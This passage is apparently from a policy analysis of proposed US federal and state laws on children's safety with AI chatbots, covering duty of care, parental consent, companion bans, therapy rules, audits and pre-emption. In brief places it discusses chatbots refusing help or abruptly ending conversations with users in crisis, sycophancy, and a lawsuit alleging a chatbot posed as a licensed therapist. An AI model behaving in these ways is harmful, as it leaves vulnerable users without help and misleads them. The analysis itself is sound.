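| CHATBOT Act | Parental consent and family accounts | Passed the same committee on 5 August |
| GUARD Act | Ban on AI companions for minors | Passed the Senate Judiciary Committee in April |
| SAFE KIDS Act | Risk assessments, a published policy and yearly audits | Introduced in June |

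The Senate Commerce Committee's *Commerce Committee Advances Kids Online Safety Legislation* reports the August votes and does not list the SAFE KIDS Act among the bills that advanced. Any bill that has not passed both chambers when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse.

### A duty of care backed by lawsuits

A duty of care is a legal duty to take reasonable precautions against foreseeable harm. Its supporters assume that companies could make chatbots safer but often don't because they value engagement more. Americans for Responsible Innovation argues that voluntary commitments can't solve this, since a company can quietly drop them when they limit growth. It cites a finding that large AI companies had kept only half of the safety commitments they made to the White House in 2023. Those commitments weren't mainly about children, so the figure is only indirect evidence. It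 is harder to answer the group's other argument, that even if the largest companies keep their promises, teenagers may move to apps whose makers promised nothing.

The main objection to a duty of care is that it is vague. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, argues in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (2026) that "harm" is subjective and that a broad duty would lead to expensive, frivolous lawsuits. Companies might protect themselves by making it harder for everyone to find helpful information about suicide, eating disorders or sexuality.

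Overcaution is a more serious problem for chatbots than for doctors and carmakers, who have long coped with negligence law's broad terms. A patient can sue a doctor who abandons them in a crisis, but a user whose chatbot ended the conversation would probably find it harder to sue. Legislators could reduce this problem by stating that an abrupt refusal can also breach the duty of care.

Nobody knows how often a chatbot's failures lead to deaths, and better drafting can't remove that difficulty. It matters because American judges sometimes decide whether a precaution was reasonable by comparing its cost with the harm it would be expected to prevent. Hazel, the invented companion app, might fail about six teenagers with signs of suicidal planning or intent each week, or 312 a year. Suppose that preventing all these failures would cost $1 million a year, and that a court counted each death as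 a loss of $10 million. If one failure in 1,000 led to a death, the expected loss would be about $3.1 million a year, so Hazel should pay for the precaution. If one in 10,000 did, the expected loss would be about $310,000 a year, and Hazel could reasonably decline.

A duty of care makes the provider pay for precautions, but it leaves much of the enforcement to families, who can sue only after an injury. Congress has been reluctant to give them even that option for chatbots. The Senate Commerce Committee removed individuals' right to sue from the Youth AI Privacy Act before advancing the bill in August, according to EPIC's *Senate Commerce Committee Advances Youth AI Privacy Act* (2026). KOSA has the best-known duty of care in Congress, but it mainly targets social media, video games, messaging apps and video streaming, so a standalone chatbot might fall outside it.

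A safety plan can make a duty of care easier to enforce, because published test results are evidence of what the provider could foresee. Americans for Responsible Innovation wants both the duty and published results. EPIC's model bill would similarly let people sue over some violations and make companies publish key safety metrics. But because the results could be used against them, providers would have a reason to test less or write vaguely, so the law would need to specify some of the tests.

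### Parental consent and controls

The U.S. Senate's *Children's Health, Advancement, Trust, Boundaries, and Oversight in Technology Act* (2026), or CHATBOT Act, treats unsupervised use and features that keep children talking as the main problems. As introduced, the bill would require a family account for any user the provider knows is under 13. Teenagers would need a parent's consent to open an account, and providers would have to close existing teenage accounts that lacked it. If a parent consented but didn't set up a family account, the settings would stay fixed at the most protective level. This partly answers the complaint that few parents use parental controls, because those settings would protect teenagers even if their parents did nothing beyond consenting.

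The version of the CHATBOT Act that passed committee would also require "reasonable efforts" to prevent chatbots from materially assisting suicide (Senate Commerce Committee, *Cruz, Schatz's CHATBOT Act Advances to the Senate Floor*). The committee's chairman, Ted Cruz, said companies would have to refer suicidal minors to crisis resources and notify parents with linked accounts (Liu 2026, *Senate Committee Advances Four Bills Aimed at Protecting Children Online*). Americans for Responsible Innovation supports the bill even though it relies mainly on parental controls.

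Parents and teenagers would bear much of the burden. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, objects that Congress would be making decisions that belong to families. Mullin (2026), in *The CHATBOT Act Forces One Parenting Model On Every Family*, calls the bill a "one-size-fits-all mandate" on how teenagers access AI. Supporters can reply that parents could change the settings through a family account. That is a good answer for parents of a ten-year-old, but parents who trust a 17-year-old to use a chatbot freely would still have to give formal consent and set up the account.

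EFF's privacy objection applies to several of the bills. Mullin argued that the House's KIDS Act would push services to work out which users are teenagers, probably with identity documents, face scans or analysis of their activity, according to Roll Call's *Kids bill faces uncertainty after House passage* (2026). Reason Foundation's *The Senate’s CHATBOT Act could undermine privacy and free speech* makes a similar criticism of the Senate bill. Under it, parents would not have to show government identification to give consent or prove their relationship to a teenager. But a provider could be responsible for knowledge "fairly implied" by the circumstances, so it would still have a reason to estimate users' ages.

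Requiring parental consent could also cut off chatbot access for teenagers who have nobody else to tell. In the survey by McBain and colleagues, about one in eight young people had sought mental health advice from a chatbot and told nobody. Some were adults, but a teenager in the same position might have to ask a parent for access or stop using the chatbot. ITIF favours parental controls in general but warns that letting parents see conversation logs could endanger children whose parents don't act in their interests.

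The bill as introduced covers only services whose "primary function" is to provide a chatbot, which could leave out chatbots built into social networks. Its consent rule applies when a teenager creates an account, so a teenager who uses a chatbot without signing in might not need consent.

### Barring minors from companion chatbots

Supporters of a ban think the simulated relationship itself endangers children, and that settings and crisis protocols can't make it safe. The GUARD Act would ban minors from AI companions, require every chatbot to verify users' ages and allow prosecutors to charge companies that harm children, according to The Fulcrum's *Senate Committee advances bill banning AI companions for children* (2026). Adults would also have to prove their age, even for help with a spreadsheet.

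An amended bill before the U.S. Senate defines a companion partly by its behaviour, such as "persistent responses suggesting affection or attachment" in a simulated relationship. It also describes protecting children from such companions as "a compelling governmental interest", which courts usually require before they uphold a law that restricts speech because of its content. Courts also ask whether a less restrictive rule would work, and opponents could cite a law like California's SB 1119, which limits companion chatbots without banning them.

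California had already considered something close to a ban. AB 1064, which the legislature passed in 2025, would have barred companies from offering children a companion chatbot that was foreseeably capable of certain harms, such as encouraging self-harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that October. He supported its aim but wrote that its broad restrictions might unintentionally lead to a total ban on minors' use of these products. He also argued that teenagers need to learn how to use AI safely. His concern about an unintended ban was reasonable, and it also applies to Connecticut's similar wording. A year later he signed the less restrictive SB 1119.

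New York's S 9051 is between the two. Tech Times' *New York Bans AI Companion Chatbots for Kids* (2026) calls it a ban, although the law prohibits particular features. The difference may be small in practice, because a chatbot that can't flatter a teenager, suggest it has feelings or remember yesterday's conversation would offer little companionship.

A ban on companion chatbots can fail because people use the same chatbot for purposes that the law treats separately. Adam Raine started using ChatGPT for schoolwork. If the law counts ChatGPT as a companion, teenagers lose a homework tool, and if it doesn't, the ban doesn't cover cases like his. ITIF adds that children often get around bans, and that bans would deprive young people of support that is available at any hour. A provider that officially has no young users also has little reason to plan for them, so a 15-year-old who got past the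 age check would be using a product designed for adults.

There is also little evidence for a complete ban. The randomised trials described earlier followed adults for a few weeks, so they can't show that every companion chatbot harms teenagers. Some legislators have moved away from a ban. According to ITIF, Senator Jon Husted's CHAT Act originally barred minors from AI companions unless a parent registered the account. His July 2026 version instead relies on users to report their own age and requires protective settings for minors.

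### Prohibiting AI from acting as a therapist

Laws on AI therapy assume that people come to harm because they receive treatment from something unqualified, or mistake a chatbot for a professional. In May 2026 Pennsylvania sued Character.AI over an allegation of this kind, that a chatbot had falsely presented itself as a licensed mental health professional. Three states passed therapy laws in 2025:

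- Illinois prohibits companies from offering therapy through AI unless a licensed professional conducts it. Professionals can use AI for administrative work, but it may not make therapeutic decisions or conduct therapy with clients. Fines can reach $10,000 per violation.
- Nevada forbids AI providers to claim that their systems can provide mental or behavioural health care, or to offer systems programmed to do so.
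- Utah allows mental health chatbots but requires them to disclose that they are AI and restricts advertising and the sale of users' data.

These laws protect adults as well as minors, but they burden companies that build mental health tools and patients who can't get other care. Illinois would probably bar a company from selling Therabot as a stand-alone treatment, although Therabot has better clinical evidence behind it than any general-purpose chatbot. People can still confide in ChatGPT, which OpenAI doesn't sell as therapy.

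Utah's approach is the most promising of the three, and it resembles a safety plan. A company gains a defence against some legal claims if it files a written policy with the state and follows it. The policy must explain how licensed therapists help develop and review the chatbot, and how the company tests that the chatbot's output is no riskier than therapy with a licensed human. ITIF praises this standard because it doesn't hold chatbots to a higher standard than human therapists. The standard is still hard to apply, because nobody has measured the risk of ordinary therapy well enough for a precise comparison.

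The SAFE KIDS Act would bar a chatbot from trying to diagnose or treat a minor unless it was designed for that purpose and regulated as a medical device. A company with good trial results could then bring such a chatbot to market, though doing so would be expensive.

### Whether published assessments change companies' behaviour

Child safety advocates distrust rules that companies write for themselves. In 2026 they criticised the House's KIDS Act, which would let platforms meet their main obligation with "reasonable policies". Mary Graw Leary, a law professor who spoke at a briefing organised by the National Center on Sexual Exploitation, warned that the bill would shield companies in court and leave the industry with "no duty to design their products with safety". *Senate Commerce Advances Kids’ Online Safety Bills* (Casper, 2026) reports that Senator Marsha Blackburn, who sponsors KOSA,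 called the House version "toothless". The same criticism could apply to safety plans if a company could defend itself merely by showing that it had followed its own weak plan.

Supporters of published plans expect outsiders to read them and put pressure on the company. The EU offers the best test so far, because the largest social networks, marketplaces and search engines have had to assess their risks under the Digital Services Act since 2023 and published their first assessments in November 2024. European civil society groups analysed these reports and found that the companies focused on harmful posts by users and paid much less attention to the design of their own services. The reports also contained little data on whether safeguards worked. A chatbot provider could easily do the same by describing its crisis filter at length and saying little about sycophancy.

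TikTok's experience suggests that enforcement matters more than publication. In April 2024 the company introduced rewards for watching videos in its TikTok Lite app in France and Spain, without first assessing the risks. Its duty to assess them gave the European Commission grounds to act quickly. The Commission opened an investigation and threatened to suspend the rewards. TikTok withdrew them within days and later made a binding commitment not to bring them back in the EU.

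Requiring companies to publish assessments has not ended disputes over their quality. In February 2026 the Commission reached a preliminary view that TikTok had failed to assess properly how its design could harm users' wellbeing, and had disregarded signs of compulsive use such as the time minors spent on the app at night. TikTok disputes this.

These examples don't prove that publication is useless. A company may fix a problem while preparing its assessment, before anyone outside could notice. Researchers also lack a good comparison group, because the EU's rules began applying to all the largest platforms at about the same time.

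Disclosure may work better when it produces a simple score that people can compare. In 1998 Los Angeles County began requiring restaurants to display their hygiene inspection grades. The economists Ginger Jin and Phillip Leslie found that hygiene scores rose and that hospital admissions for food-borne illness fell by about 20%. In 2019, however, Daniel Ho and colleagues re-examined the data and found no convincing evidence of the health benefit. Publishing chatbot scores could likewise improve performance on the tests without measurably changing self-harm. The scores would still be more informative than a plan without numbers, particularly if outsiders ran the tests.

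### The SAFE KIDS Act's audited plan

The SAFE KIDS Act, the closest federal equivalent to the state safety plans, addresses several of these objections. Senators John Curtis and Adam Schiff introduced it on 23 June 2026, according to Ripon Advance's *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis* (2026).

The U.S. Senate's *SAFE KIDS Act* would require providers to assess risks to children before releasing a chatbot, before adding a materially different feature and once a year. Providers would have to consider data from actual use and publish the risks they found, whereas California lets them keep their assessments private. An independent auditor would test the chatbot's replies every year through controlled accounts. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) would receive a confidential report, and the public would receive a redacted summary. Qualified researchers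 could request combined data on which safeguards work.

The bill directly addresses Graw Leary's concern, because complying with it would be no defence to a lawsuit. A provider that failed to maintain a required safeguard would also face a penalty of $1,000 per violation for each user, so a single failure affecting all of Hazel's 200,000 teenagers could cost $200 million.

The burden on small providers is the bill's main weakness. It has no minimum number of users, so even Dogwood, the invented app with 200,000 users, would need an audit every year. The audit rules also have a drafting problem. The provider must pay for the audit, but the auditor can't accept money from any chatbot provider during the audit or have received any in the previous three years. Read literally, the rules would make an auditor wait until the end of the audit to be paid, and then bar it from auditing another chatbot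 for three years. Congress could solve this by having the FTC collect fees and pay the auditors.

Like the other federal bills in the table, the SAFE KIDS Act focuses on minors. A provider would have to treat every user as a child until it verified that they were an adult. After that, the provider would not have to assess whether its chatbot reinforced that adult's delusions.

### Whether federal law would override the states

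A federal law can be a floor, which lets states go further, or a ceiling, which replaces even stricter state rules. For example, New York's new law prohibits a chatbot from using personal information that a minor disclosed more than 12 hours earlier. According to Casper, the committee's version of the Youth AI Privacy Act has a default limit of 30 days, which parents could extend. Hazel would have to follow the 12-hour rule in New York if the federal limit were a floor, but not if it were a ceiling.

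The House changed the KIDS Act before the vote to allow stricter state laws. Frank Pallone, the Democrat who negotiated the compromise, told members that these could include a duty of care. The SAFE KIDS Act would preserve state laws that are "at least as protective" of users. That phrase could cause disputes over New York's memory rule, which is better for privacy but arguably worse for safety.

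Industry is lobbying over the CHATBOT Act's effect on state laws. In *By Empowering Parents and Narrowly Defining the Tools Covered* (2026), the Association for Competitive Technology, an industry group, welcomed the bill but called improving its pre-emption provision "a high priority". The group did not want the bill to add to the patchwork of state laws, which suggests that the original wording would have left many of them in place. The GUARD Act's ban for minors would make many state rules about their use of AI companions redundant, but state crisis protocols for adults would survive unless Congress expressly overrode them.

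The patchwork of state laws is a burden, especially for a company of Hazel's size. But most of these laws share the same basic requirements, so one carefully designed product can meet many of them. Conflicts between the laws, such as the one over memory, are a better reason for federal rules than the number of laws. A federal minimum standard wouldn't remove those conflicts, although the SAFE KIDS Act would reduce duplication by letting the FTC accept a comparable state audit.

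Stan (2026) reported in *White House offers to trade state AI preemption* in June that the White House was negotiating a broader deal, which would block state AI laws in return for passing KOSA, federal age verification and the NO FAKES Act, which deals with AI imitations of real people. Unless the deal exempted state child safety laws, it could replace California's risk assessments for companion chatbots with a federal duty of care that might not apply to those chatbots.
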